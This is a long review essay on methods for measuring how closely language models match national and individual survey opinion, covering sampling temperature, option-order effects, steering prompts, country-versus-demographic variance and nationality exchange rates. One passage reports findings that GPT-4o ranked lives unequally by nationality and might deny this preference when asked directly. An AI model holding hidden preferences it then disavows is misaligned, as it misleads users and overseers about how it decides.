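A country's distribution summarises the answers of many people, while a model's comes from a single respondent. Durmus and colleagues took the model's distribution from token probabilities, the chances it assigned to the letters A, B, C and so on as the next piece of text. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, also compares a model's internal probabilities with survey results. Other researchers ask the same question many times and count the answers, which amounts to sampling from those probabilities. With either method, a result of 60 percent for "agree" describes how likely one model is to give that answer, not the share of a population that agrees.

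The spread also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1 have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 2. Luther and Brown set the temperature to 2 for the repeated runs that they treated as a population, and another value would have produced a different population from the same model.

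Chatbots are also bad at varying their answers to match a requested distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this with GPT-4o in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. In one test, which resembled a country split between two extremes, they told the model to pick one of five options, giving the first and last a 50 percent chance each and the others none. In 200 separate requests, it picked the first every time. Yet when they asked the model to write the distribution in a single reply, it was off by only about 3 percentage points on average across five such tasks.

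The same gap appeared with real opinions. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o play 100 Americans with different backgrounds and answer 100 Pew questions as each of them. About 46 percent of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real ones. When they instead asked the model to estimate how Americans had answered, the figure was 22 percent.

Using *SimBench*, which combines GlobalOpinionQA with 19 other datasets, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) likewise found that chatbots do much better when they state a distribution than when researchers read it from token probabilities. Stated distributions are therefore better for simulating a survey, but they show what a model knows about a country rather than the answers it gives by default.

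Overconfidence also removes the advantage of comparing distributions. If a model puts all its probability on one option, the similarity score depends only on the share of people who chose that option, not on how everyone else answered. Durmus and colleagues' model came close to this on some questions. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent. Among human respondents, 41 percent in the United States, 49 percent in Turkey and 83 percent in Russia chose the economy.

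### When random answers look like a culture

The opposite problem is that a model can score high when its answers are close to random. On the WVS abortion question, a model that gives each of the ten ratings the same probability has a similarity of 0.71 to Chile, based on the figures in the first section and leaving out people who gave no rating. That is higher than the similarity between Australians and Chileans, which is 0.63, and the similarity for a model that always gives the most common Chilean answer, which is 0.34.

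The random model is slightly closer to Australia, at 0.73, because Australian answers are spread a little more evenly over the ten ratings. The usual measure of evenness is normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i \log c_i$$

where $k$ is the number of options. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when every option is equally popular. On abortion it is 0.88 for Chile and 0.91 for Australia.

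Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that real models behave enough like a model that answers at random to distort alignment scores. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey that covers sex, schooling and health insurance, among other topics. Every model leaned towards the option labelled "A", whatever its content. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", small models favoured "I", perhaps because "A" and "I" both often start English sentences. Depending on the order of the options on one question, GPT-2 could have appeared to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population.

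To remove these effects, they asked each question with the options in many orders and averaged the results. The base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, then gave nearly uniform answers to every question. For example, if a model always picks "A", its answers look like a firm opinion when the order is fixed, but they average out to uniform when each option appears equally often as "A".

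Models trained to follow instructions varied more between questions but mostly came no closer to the census figures. GPT-4 did best, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then compared the models' answers with those of each American state's population. The more evenly a state's answers were spread, the more "aligned" the models appeared with it. They repeated the analysis on the Pew and WVS questions from GlobalOpinionQA, using Durmus and colleagues' metric, and found the same relationship across 60 countries. Every model they tested on those questions gave answers closer to a uniform distribution than to any country's answers.

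This is a failure of discriminant validity, because an alignment score should depend on whether the model and a group hold similar opinions, but here it largely followed how evenly the group's answers were spread. A country where 30 percent support a law and one where 70 percent do have equally even splits, so a model that answers at random would match both equally well, although their majorities disagree. If the scores put the groups in the same order for nearly every model, that order reflects the groups rather than any particular model.

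This doesn't settle the question for Durmus and colleagues' model, which was not among the 43 and was often very confident where the others were close to random. Durmus and colleagues also shuffled the answer options and reported that their main conclusions hardly changed. Shuffling guards against a preference for certain positions, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the link with evenness both before and after they corrected for order. A direct check would be to see whether Americans, Canadians and Australians give more evenly spread answers to these questions than other people do. Until someone does that for the Anthropic model, its Western lean is plausible, but evenness remains an untested alternative explanation.

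The evidence also comes mostly from older models. Some of the largest chat models in the study, including two versions of Llama 3, already did not fit the pattern on a set of American opinion polls, at least before the correction for order. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that newer chatbots tend to give one answer too often instead of spreading their answers too evenly.

To remedy this, they shuffled the options and reworded the questions between requests, which made the simulated Americans' answers more varied and cut the distance from the Pew results by 21 percent. That may be useful for simulating a survey, but the match improved because the model is sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt. A distribution score doesn't distinguish this noise from real differences of opinion.

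### Measuring from a random baseline

Hu and colleagues built the random model into their scoring. In its simplest form, their score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{distance from model to people}}{\text{distance from uniform answers to people}}\right)$$

so random answers earn 0 and a perfect match earns 100. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. Training to follow instructions improved the scores on questions where people largely agree and lowered them on questions where people are divided.

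Such a baseline makes it much harder to mistake random answers for similarity to a population, but it doesn't fully correct a ranking of countries. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for a whole dataset, because the simple formula fails when people's answers are uniform. Within a dataset, a near-random model would therefore still score higher on populations with evenly spread answers.

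Another test of discriminant validity is whether a model's scores differ between countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had nearly the same score for each of the six countries it matched best, and concluded that the model had captured an average view shared across countries. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) proposes a measure of how far countries differ from their common average, which researchers can compute for both real and simulated people. If the simulated countries differ much less, the model understates the differences between countries. The measure covers only the size of these differences, so a model that swapped Chile's answers with Australia's would still pass.

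### Does a better command of Danish make a model more Danish?

Durmus and colleagues' linguistic condition used language as a proxy for culture, and it worked poorly, possibly because the model was too weak in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models come closer to a population's values as they get better at its language. They used three sizes of Google's Gemma, three sizes of the open model OLMo, and three successive OpenAI models, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

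They asked a model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, such as same-sex marriage, and to report the replies, instead of giving it multiple-choice questions. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, labelled each reply as for, against or neither, and its labels matched human labels 91 percent of the time. With seven replies in favour, one against and two neutral, the "value polarity score" is 7/8, or 0.875. The human equivalent is the share of people in favour in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Alignment is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores across topics.

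Rank correlation measures whether a model ranks views correctly by popularity. A model that overestimated support for everything by the same amount would still score a perfect 1. The measure also separates countries poorly, since most correlations between countries in the study ranged from 0.7 to 0.95. The highest model score was around 0.7.

The regression predicts the alignment of each response as

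$$\mu = \alpha_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{language}} \times \text{consistency} + \beta_{\text{family, language}} \times \text{capability}$$

The term $\alpha$ gives each model its own starting level, because responses from one model resemble each other. Capability is the model's performance on standard tests in the language. The coefficient on capability can differ for each combination of model family and language, and a positive coefficient means more capable models were better aligned. Consistency is how well a model's scores agree when it gets the same topics again.

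| Family | English | Danish | Dutch | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| OLMo | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| OpenAI | −0.24 | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.30 |

All the Gemma coefficients were significant. Rystrøm and colleagues concluded that language skill and cultural alignment have no consistent relationship. This is a fair warning against assuming that one brings the other, but each coefficient is based on only three models, so the results are weak evidence of how a fourth model in a family would behave.

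Consistency had a positive effect in every language, with coefficients between 0.41 and 0.72. It belongs in the regression because noise weakens correlations. Suppose a model's underlying views correlate 0.9 with Denmark's. If its consistency is 0.25, the expected correlation is $0.9 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 0.45$, ignoring error in the human data. If its consistency rises to 0.64, the expected correlation rises to 0.72. The model would seem much more aligned with Denmark, even though only its consistency had changed. All the models were less consistent than resampled human data, whose consistency ranged from 0.66 to 0.84.

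The study also compared each model's alignment with American and with local values. All nine models were closer to American values in English and Portuguese, but only one was in Danish and none were in Dutch. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that languages spoken mainly in one country give a model more uniform training text. Two languages of each kind, all European, are too few to establish this, and Danish and Dutch differ from Portuguese in many other ways.

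*SimBench*, by contrast, found that more capable models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.94 between its scores and those on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. But Hu and colleagues named the group in the prompt and asked for its distribution, all in English, so a model could succeed by knowing facts about people. Rystrøm and colleagues asked questions in languages such as Danish without specifying whose opinions the model should give. They chose this ambiguity deliberately, because people who use chatbots rarely state their nationality.

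Rystrøm and colleagues report that a model's answers agree less between languages than within one. This is evidence that language affects the output, but poor translation or weaker skill in Danish would also reduce agreement. For language to work as a proxy for culture, the model's answers in a language must also move towards those of the people who speak it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the language of a prompt changed how models judged moral dilemmas, but that the changes only partly matched known cultural patterns.

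## The MIT test of stability, extrapolation and steering

Whatever language the questions are in, survey-based tests of cultural alignment rest on three assumptions. Khan and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named and tested them in a paper for a computing conference in June 2025:

- **Stability:** cultural alignment belongs to the model, so it stays much the same when a question looks different but means the same.
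- **Extrapolability:** alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment with it on others.
- **Steerability:** a prompt can reliably make the model answer as people from a given culture would.

The MIT researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. For most experiments, they switched off random word choice and averaged the results of three runs.

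### Reversed and relabelled options

To test stability directly, Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that had four-point answer scales and human answers from 15 countries. One question asks how important religion is in your life. In one version, 1 meant "very important" and 4 meant "not at all important", and in another the order was reversed. They also varied whether the model had to reply with the number or the full text of the option.

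The researchers converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. The shifts were often larger, so changing the layout of a question could change a model's answers by more than a typical difference in national opinion.

This yardstick is a small difference, however, because national averages lie much closer together than individual answers do. On the same 0-to-1 scale, individual Chileans' ratings of abortion in the first section have a standard deviation of 0.33. One step on a four-point scale is also 0.33, so a model that moves one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions has an average shift of 0.114.

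The right comparison is still 0.114 for a claim about countries, such as that a model is closer to France than to Japan, and instability of this size is a serious problem for such a claim. A researcher would have to show people both layouts to say that models are less stable than people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) cites earlier research in which order effects on people were generally modest. In its own test, flipping the answer scale moved the average answers of Phi-3 Mini, a small model, by about 0.20.

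The exact sizes in the MIT study are also uncertain. Its text describes the effect as the difference between the average answers in two conditions, but its formula is

$$|w_1\mu_1 - w_2\mu_2|$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages and $w_1$ and $w_2$ the shares of the sample in each condition. With equal shares, this gives half the difference. If Khan and colleagues followed the formula, the real shifts were twice as large as they reported.

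The paper's title, *Randomness, Not Representation*, doesn't quite fit this experiment. Random word choice was switched off, so a shift caused by the layout is mostly a systematic error.

### Judging cover letters

Khan and colleagues also tested the models without asking about values directly. They had GPT-4o use 813 cover letters for technology jobs to write 100 pairs of letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The letters in each pair had opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The researchers then asked the five models which applicants they preferred.

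They then varied four features of the task. The model either compared two letters or rated each one separately, on a scale of four, five or six points. It played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and in some runs it had to give reasons. An asterisk marks effects with p < 0.01.

| Dimension | Comparing or rating separately | Scale length | Role | Giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
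| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

The columns for scale length and role give the spread of several averages, while the other two give the difference between two averages, so effect sizes are not comparable across all four columns. Thirteen of the 24 effects are significant at this level. Scale length mattered least in absolute terms, and power distance hardly changed under any variation except role.

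Some of the changes were less trivial than Khan and colleagues suggest. They told the hiring manager that the organisation was "focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to favour an applicant who thinks long-term, and role had its largest effect on the dimension of long-term thinking. The instructions for giving reasons were also confusing, because they told the model to reason before rating the letters but the reply format put the rating first.

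This experiment also lacks a human comparison, because no recruiters rated the letters. Khan and colleagues chose some of these changes because psychologists had found that they affect people. For instance, people can reverse a preference when they judge two things separately instead of side by side, and explaining a choice can change it. The experiment therefore can't show that models are less consistent than recruiters. But it does show that using only one version of the task could lead a researcher to a conclusion about long-term orientation that another version would contradict.

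### From a few dimensions to the rest

To test extrapolation, the researchers randomly divided 65 countries into five groups of 13. They gave each model one group and had it answer Hofstede's questionnaire as a person from each country. They then clustered the countries by the similarity of their scores on all six dimensions, and again using every smaller set of dimensions. They did the same with the human scores.

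The adjusted Rand index measures how well two sortings agree. It is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical clusters. With few dimensions, the index was near chance for both models and humans. With most of the dimensions, it rose above 0.8 for both and was somewhat higher for the models. Khan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from a few dimensions is unreliable.

The design makes the rise almost inevitable, because the smaller sets overlap with the reference. Suppose the six dimensions were completely unrelated and equally spread out. The squared distances between countries on $k$ of the dimensions would still correlate with those on all six:

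$$r = \sqrt{k/6}$$

That is 0.41 for one dimension, 0.71 for three and 0.91 for five, even though no dimension would predict any other. A proper test would sort the countries on three dimensions and compare the result with sorting them on the other three.

Because each model was assigned different countries, differences between models could also look like differences between countries. If Claude tends to give higher ratings than GPT-4o, the 13 countries assigned to Claude may cluster together for that reason. That tendency would affect several dimensions at once, which might be why the models' clusters agreed better than the human ones.

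The low agreement with few dimensions is more informative, but mainly about Hofstede's framework. National scores on one dimension don't predict much about the others, which is why he used several. The assumption Khan and colleagues state, however, is that a model close to Denmark on some issues is also close to Denmark on others. They could have tested this by measuring each model's distance from every country on half of the 180 opinion questions and checking whether it predicted the distances on the other half.

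### Steering towards 15 countries

The steering test reused the 180 opinion questions and 15 countries. One prompt told the model to imagine being a person from the country and to convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answers. A program called DSPy built the other prompt automatically, using half of the questions and their human answers.

Khan and colleagues treated each set of answers as a point in a space with one axis per question. They divided the average distance between models and countries by the average distance between countries. The ratio was 6.14 with the first prompt and 1.94 with the optimised one. Even the best single model had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38, respectively. They concluded that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a culture than a model is.

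But the human points in this comparison are national averages, and a real person would also be far from them. The table shows the estimated ratio for three imaginary respondents, assuming that the standard deviation on each question is 0.114 across national averages and 0.3 across individuals within a country. Two countries would then typically differ by $0.114\sqrt{2} = 0.16$.

| Respondent | Ratio |
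|---|---|
| Knows the exact national average but must pick the nearest option | about 1.2 |
| A real person from one of the countries | about 2.1 |
| Picks options at random | about 2.5 |
| Models with the optimised prompt | 1.94 |
| Models with the simple prompt | 6.14 |

A ratio of 1.94 is therefore roughly what an actual Brazilian or Turk would get. That is poor for a model meant to give the typical national answer, but it doesn't show that the model answers unlike any human. The measure also seems to average over all pairs of models and countries, so a model playing a Japanese person would count as distant from Jordan, even though it should be distant. A better test of steering is whether the model moves closer to Japan than to the other 14 countries.

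The figure of 6.14 is harder to explain. It implies a typical distance of 0.99 per question on a scale 1 wide, as if the models had picked one extreme whenever nearly everyone in a country picked the other. If 0.114 is instead the typical difference between two countries, the distance is still 0.70, far more than random answers would produce. Either the two benchmarks were calculated differently, or something besides poor steering enlarged the ratio, such as answers coded in the wrong direction.

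Sukiennik and colleagues found nearly the opposite failure on Hofstede's dimensions, where their models gave different countries very similar scores. Steering can fail by ignoring the country or by exaggerating its traits, and a single average distance doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Does GPT-4o value some lives more than others?

The best-known part of the MIT study concerns a claim by another group. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, had asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, replying only "A" or "B". From many such choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number that is higher the more often the model prefers it. For lives saved in a country, they fitted the curve

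$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

where $N$ is the number of people. Comparing the curves gave exchange rates, and for GPT-4o about 10 American lives equalled one Japanese life. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. *Utility Engineering* (2025) originally presented this in its main text. The final version keeps the claim but moves the details to an appendix.

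Khan and colleagues suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, using every pair of the same 11 countries in both orders. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model favoured some nationalities. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time, so every country scored exactly 0.50. The researchers described such answers as "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

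Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. They found that in a forced choice, a model with no preference between two outcomes often picks "A" every time, or "B" every time, regardless of which outcome the letter stands for. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which turns this habit into a 50–50 split. If GPT-4o had no leaning between nationalities, their method should have given equal exchange rates. The forced choices also contain a real pattern, since the fitted utilities predicted 92 percent of GPT-4o's choices on pairs not used to fit them, against about 50 percent for a simulated model that answered at random. Mazeika and colleagues had also noted that the model might deny the preference if asked outright, which is close to what Khan and colleagues found.

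But a consistent leaning can be very weak, and the exchange rate does not show how weak. If one Japanese life has a utility 0.5 higher than one American life, then $e^{0.5/a}$ American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life. That number is 1.6 when $a = 1$, but 12 when $a = 0.2$ and the model's choices depend little on how many people are saved. A slight preference between the countries can therefore produce a large ratio if the model is insensitive to numbers.

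The neutral answers are also ambiguous. A model that values all lives equally should choose "No preference" between one Japanese person and one American, but a model trained to avoid the subject might do the same. Unequal numbers would distinguish the two, because a model that values lives equally should save ten Americans over one Japanese person.

Other studies suggest that the effect of neutral options varies widely by task. A second 2026 paper called *Mind the Gap*, unrelated to the one on Asian public opinion, let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when they stated their preferences, and they did so in 48 to 100 percent of cases. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" to tests of social bias. Among the remaining answers, preferences rarely shifted by more than 5 percentage points. Models that abstained more were not reliably less biased, so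 choosing the neutral option is poor evidence that a model is unbiased.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings affect anything else. Seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, again ranked lives by nationality coherently under forced choice. The researchers then told each model that if its essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked high or low. Some outcomes involved saving lives in particular countries, while others concerned religions, animal species or policies. Judges who didn't know the prize preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the model to do well raised the figure to 76.8 percent, so the models had room to improve.

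This counts against reading the exchange rates as goals that the model pursues, but it doesn't rule out unequal treatment in decisions about people. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models how much compensation a user should get for a 60-minute delay, changing only the user's country. The models recommended the most for Europeans and mostly the least for Africans, even though they were not forced to choose between people. Differences in income explain some of this, but the amounts for Asia and South America were low even relative to national income.

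### Do newer models behave the same way?

Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments were limited and that the three assumptions might hold in particular circumstances. They wrote that their work "should not be understood as showing that [evaluations of cultural alignment] are fundamentally invalid". Later studies have repeated parts of the test on other models, and their results agree only partly.

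Order effects now vary widely between models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies models giving in to users rather than culture, found that order effects were mostly small. For 83 percent of model-question combinations, the answer was the same in all 33 repeats, 12 of which had the options reversed. The exception was GPT-5 mini, whose answers shifted by up to 23 percentage points. It favoured the first option in one answer format and the last option in two others, so correcting for the bias in one format would have worsened the bias in another.

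*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found systematic order effects in every model it tested on American opinion polls, including small versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral. Scale length mattered mainly on two-point scales. Results were fairly stable on scales of four points or more, which is consistent with the small effects of scale length in the cover-letter test.

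Changing the task around a question poses the most direct challenge to stability in newer models. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The models' choices differed significantly in 37 percent of the comparisons between two contexts. The figure was 55 percent for Claude, the most capable of the five, and 25 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, so greater capability did not bring stability.

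In a separate experiment with 50 outcomes, the broad order of preferences stayed the same when the context changed, but exchange rates between outcomes, including lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Rewording the prompt had much less effect. A score from a bare survey question therefore describes the model only in that setting, even when the score is perfectly stable there. A different answer in a Reddit post isn't necessarily an error, since people also write differently for different readers.

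Newer evidence on steering is less discouraging than the ratio of 6.14. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tested how accurately nine open models reproduced human value judgments in 59 countries. Accuracy varied by model, and the two smallest Qwen models did consistently badly. GLM-4-9B was the most accurate, but its accuracy was still relatively uneven across countries. Abels and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B's answers moved towards those of the country named in the prompt, but not far enough. These models respond to the country in the prompt, so it is too strong to conclude that steering fails in general, but a model that is accurate on average may still imitate a particular country badly.

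## Differences between people of the same country

A researcher who tells a model to answer as a person from Brazil assumes that being Brazilian is linked to holding certain values. Social scientists have argued for decades about how strong that link is. The dispute affects any alignment score that uses country as a proxy for culture, as many of the papers in Adilazuarda and colleagues' survey do.

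### The case against nations and the reply

In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's questionnaire or a similar one. They argue that country is a good proxy for culture only if people within a country have similar values and people in different countries have different ones. To test this, they used data from 32 countries and regions to measure how much of the variation in four of Hofstede's dimensions was between countries and how much was within them. Only 16 to 21 percent was between countries, and about 80 percent was within them.

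Other groupings sometimes explained more of the variation in values than country did. Seven broad occupations, from workers to top managers and students, accounted for about half of the variation in power distance. Occupation also explained more of the variation in individualism than country did, but less of the variation in masculinity (12.8 percent against 18.5 percent). Age and sex explained very little. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a builder down the street. They limit this claim to the kind of values Hofstede studied and accept that language, food and customs may follow national borders more closely.

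They also grouped the data by national conditions such as economic freedom and corruption, and some of these seemed to explain far more of the variation than country did. That is odd, because sorting countries into a few broad classes discards information, so the classes shouldn't explain more than the countries themselves. The advantage probably comes from changes over time, from the merging of small countries into regions, or from gaps in the data. The result is therefore weak evidence that economic freedom distinguishes cultures better than nationality does.

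Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) give the best-known defence of using nations as units of cultural analysis in *On “Nationology”*. Two of them, Welzel and Minkov, also defend national indices against the demand that answers to their questions correlate among individuals. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so researchers should not look for it in differences between individuals. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that keeps its citizens and subcultures in orbit around a common centre.

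When they averaged people's World Values Survey answers by town or region, differences between nations explained most of the variation in those averages. Random differences between individuals cancel out in the averaging, and they call this the "miracle of aggregation". Ethnic, linguistic, religious and demographic groupings explained almost nothing further.

### Why both findings can hold

Suppose that national averages on some value have a variance of 1, and that people within each country have a variance of 4 around their national average. If researchers average the answers of $n$ random residents at a time, country explains this share of the variation:

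$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/n}$$

The share is 20 percent for single individuals ($n = 1$) and $1/1.04$, or about 96 percent, for averages of 100 residents, even though people's values are the same in both calculations.

The abortion ratings in the first section show the same pattern. Although the Chilean and Australian averages are far apart, nationality explains only 17 percent of the variation between individuals when the two countries are weighted equally. In about one in five random pairs of a Chilean and an Australian, the Chilean finds abortion more justifiable. If each data point were instead the average of 100 people from one country, nationality would explain 95 percent of the variation.

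Averaging doesn't guarantee a high figure for towns, however, because the residents of a town aren't a random sample of the country. If 0.5 of the 4 units of within-country variance lay between towns, country would explain only 65 percent of the variation in averages of 100 townspeople. So Akaliyski and colleagues did discover that towns in the same country have fairly similar average values.

The 80 percent figure also needs careful interpretation, because each data point in Taras and colleagues' analysis is the average of a study's sample. If those samples had been random, averaging would have cancelled out most individual differences, and country should have explained nearly all the variation. It explained only about a fifth, so samples from the same country must have differed in ways that averaging can't remove. For example, one study might have surveyed students in 1985 and another managers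 in 2005. Town averages hide differences between occupations because each town includes people from many of them, but those differences remain when a study samples only managers. This may be why the two teams reached such different conclusions from averaged data.

Taras and colleagues cite even lower numbers for individuals. Hofstede reported that country accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in survey answers, and a later analysis of the same data put it at 1 to 7 percent. Even at 4.2 percent, if the answers of 1,000 random residents were averaged for each country, country would explain 98 percent of the variation in those averages.

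National averages are the right target for a company that wants to forecast a national poll, but they are much less helpful for one that wants a chatbot to suit individual users. If the variance is 1 between countries and 4 within them, guessing the worldwide average for everyone gives a typical error of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. Guessing each person's exact national average still gives a typical error of 2. Perfect alignment with every country's average would therefore bring a model only about 11 percent closer to the individuals it talks to.

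### Matched Egyptians and Americans

One way to avoid national averages is to compare a model with individual people. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) selected 303 pairs of World Values Survey respondents, each made up of an Egyptian and an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They described each person to four models, including GPT-3.5, and had the models answer 30 questions as that person. They then compared the models' answers with the person's own.

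On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the models averaged 59 for the Americans and 47 for the Egyptians. Across both countries, the models were more accurate for people with higher social class and more education. AlKhamissi and colleagues stress that there is "no singular, narrow Egyptian archetype" for a model to match.

These scores leave out every question on which the two members of a pair gave the same answer. This makes it easier to see whether a model can tell the countries apart, but it also exaggerates how much they differ, because it ignores the questions on which an Egyptian and an American agree. The study also doesn't estimate the highest score a model could achieve. Two Egyptians with the same age, class and schooling often disagree, so no model could score 100 from such a description. Without an estimate of how often they disagree, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall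 from 100 is due to the model.

### Ten models and 50,116 respondents

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) made the broadest comparison so far between models and individual people in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They used the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, which consists of interviews with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They chose this survey partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey and its results in training. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two settings of Mistral Medium 3.5.

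Each model got every question 20 times in English, with no country or persona in the prompt, so this is a study of default answers. The researchers took the model's most common answer and scored its closeness to each respondent's answer:

$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_p - a_m|}{R}$$

Here $a_p$ is the person's answer, $a_m$ is the model's and $R$ is the number of options. If a respondent picks 2 on a five-point scale and the model picks 4, the score is $1 - 2/5 = 0.6$. A person's alignment with the model is their average score over all questions.

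The paper gives the range of the score as 0 to 1, but the score can't reach 0. Two answers on a five-point scale are at most 4 apart, so total disagreement scores 0.2, and on an 11-point scale it scores 0.09. This hardly affects comparisons between groups, but it inflates the raw scores.

The formula also tends to give higher scores to models that choose the middle option. If people's answers were spread evenly over five points, a model that always answered 3 would score 0.76, and one that always answered 1 would score 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 0.745, and was one of the models that often chose the middle. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model's values are closest to Europeans'.

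Differences between groups of people are more informative. The table shows some of these differences, averaged over the ten models. The last column converts each difference into steps on a five-point scale, where one step equals 0.2.

| Groups compared (higher score first) | Gap | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 |
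| People most and least at ease with their household income | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.05 |

Scores also rose with education and jumped noticeably between a master's degree and a doctorate. People in white-collar jobs scored higher, while unemployed people and more religious people scored lower. Among religious groups, Muslims scored furthest below average. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was larger than the gap between groups on any single demographic variable.

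These results agree with those of AlKhamissi and colleagues on class and education, although the two studies used mostly different models, questions and countries, and the earlier models were prompted to answer as personas. This agreement makes a bias towards better-off people more credible. The studies disagree about sex, since the earlier models matched men better.

The gaps are small, and a few topics may account for much of them. Some questions were about gay rights and equality between men and women, and models usually either refuse to answer these or support equality. Wightman and colleagues suggest that this might explain why religious people, and perhaps also men, scored lower. Recalculating the gaps without these questions would show whether the models differ from religious Europeans on anything else.

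Wightman and colleagues checked whether people's answering styles could explain the results by scoring a hypothetical model that always picked the middle of the scale. Groups that give less extreme answers were closer to this model, but the pattern didn't match the main findings.

They also resampled each model's 20 answers to test how much the models' inconsistency affects the scores. DeepSeek V4's overall score ranged from about 0.59 to 0.65, while the gaps between groups stayed much the same. They conclude that the differences between groups are stable, but that a particular score for a model and a group means little. However, every run used the same wording and order of options, so the test doesn't rule out the layout effects that Khan and colleagues found.

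### What country explains

Wightman and colleagues then tried to predict each person's alignment score. Country alone explained 15 to 22 percent of the variation for most models, with a low of 7.3 percent for Mistral Large and a high of 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It predicted scores at least as well as all 15 demographic variables together, including income, education, occupation and religion.

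Country and the demographic variables together predicted a person's closeness to a chatbot clearly better than either did separately. The best combined predictions explained 27.8 percent of the variation for DeepSeek V4 and 42.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. This fits poorly with Akaliyski and colleagues' claim that demographic groups add almost nothing to nations, but they studied people's values rather than their closeness to a chatbot.

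A method that allowed the variables to interact did only slightly better than one that added up their effects, so having a low income seems to go with roughly the same loss of alignment in Sweden as in Bulgaria. This partly supports Taras and colleagues' idea that class differences extend across borders. Still, more than half of the variation remained unexplained for every model. Two people with the same nationality, income, schooling and religion can be at quite different distances from the same chatbot, so replacing "Bulgarian" with "poor Bulgarian Orthodox woman" would account for only some of the differences between people.

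Swedes may score higher just because more of them are rich, educated and secular. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of people as the whole survey. They estimated how likely a person with certain characteristics was to live in each country, then weighted each respondent by the inverse of the probability for their own country. If 20 percent of respondents with one profile live in Sweden, but only 2 percent of those with another do, a Swede with the second profile counts ten times as much as a Swede with the first.

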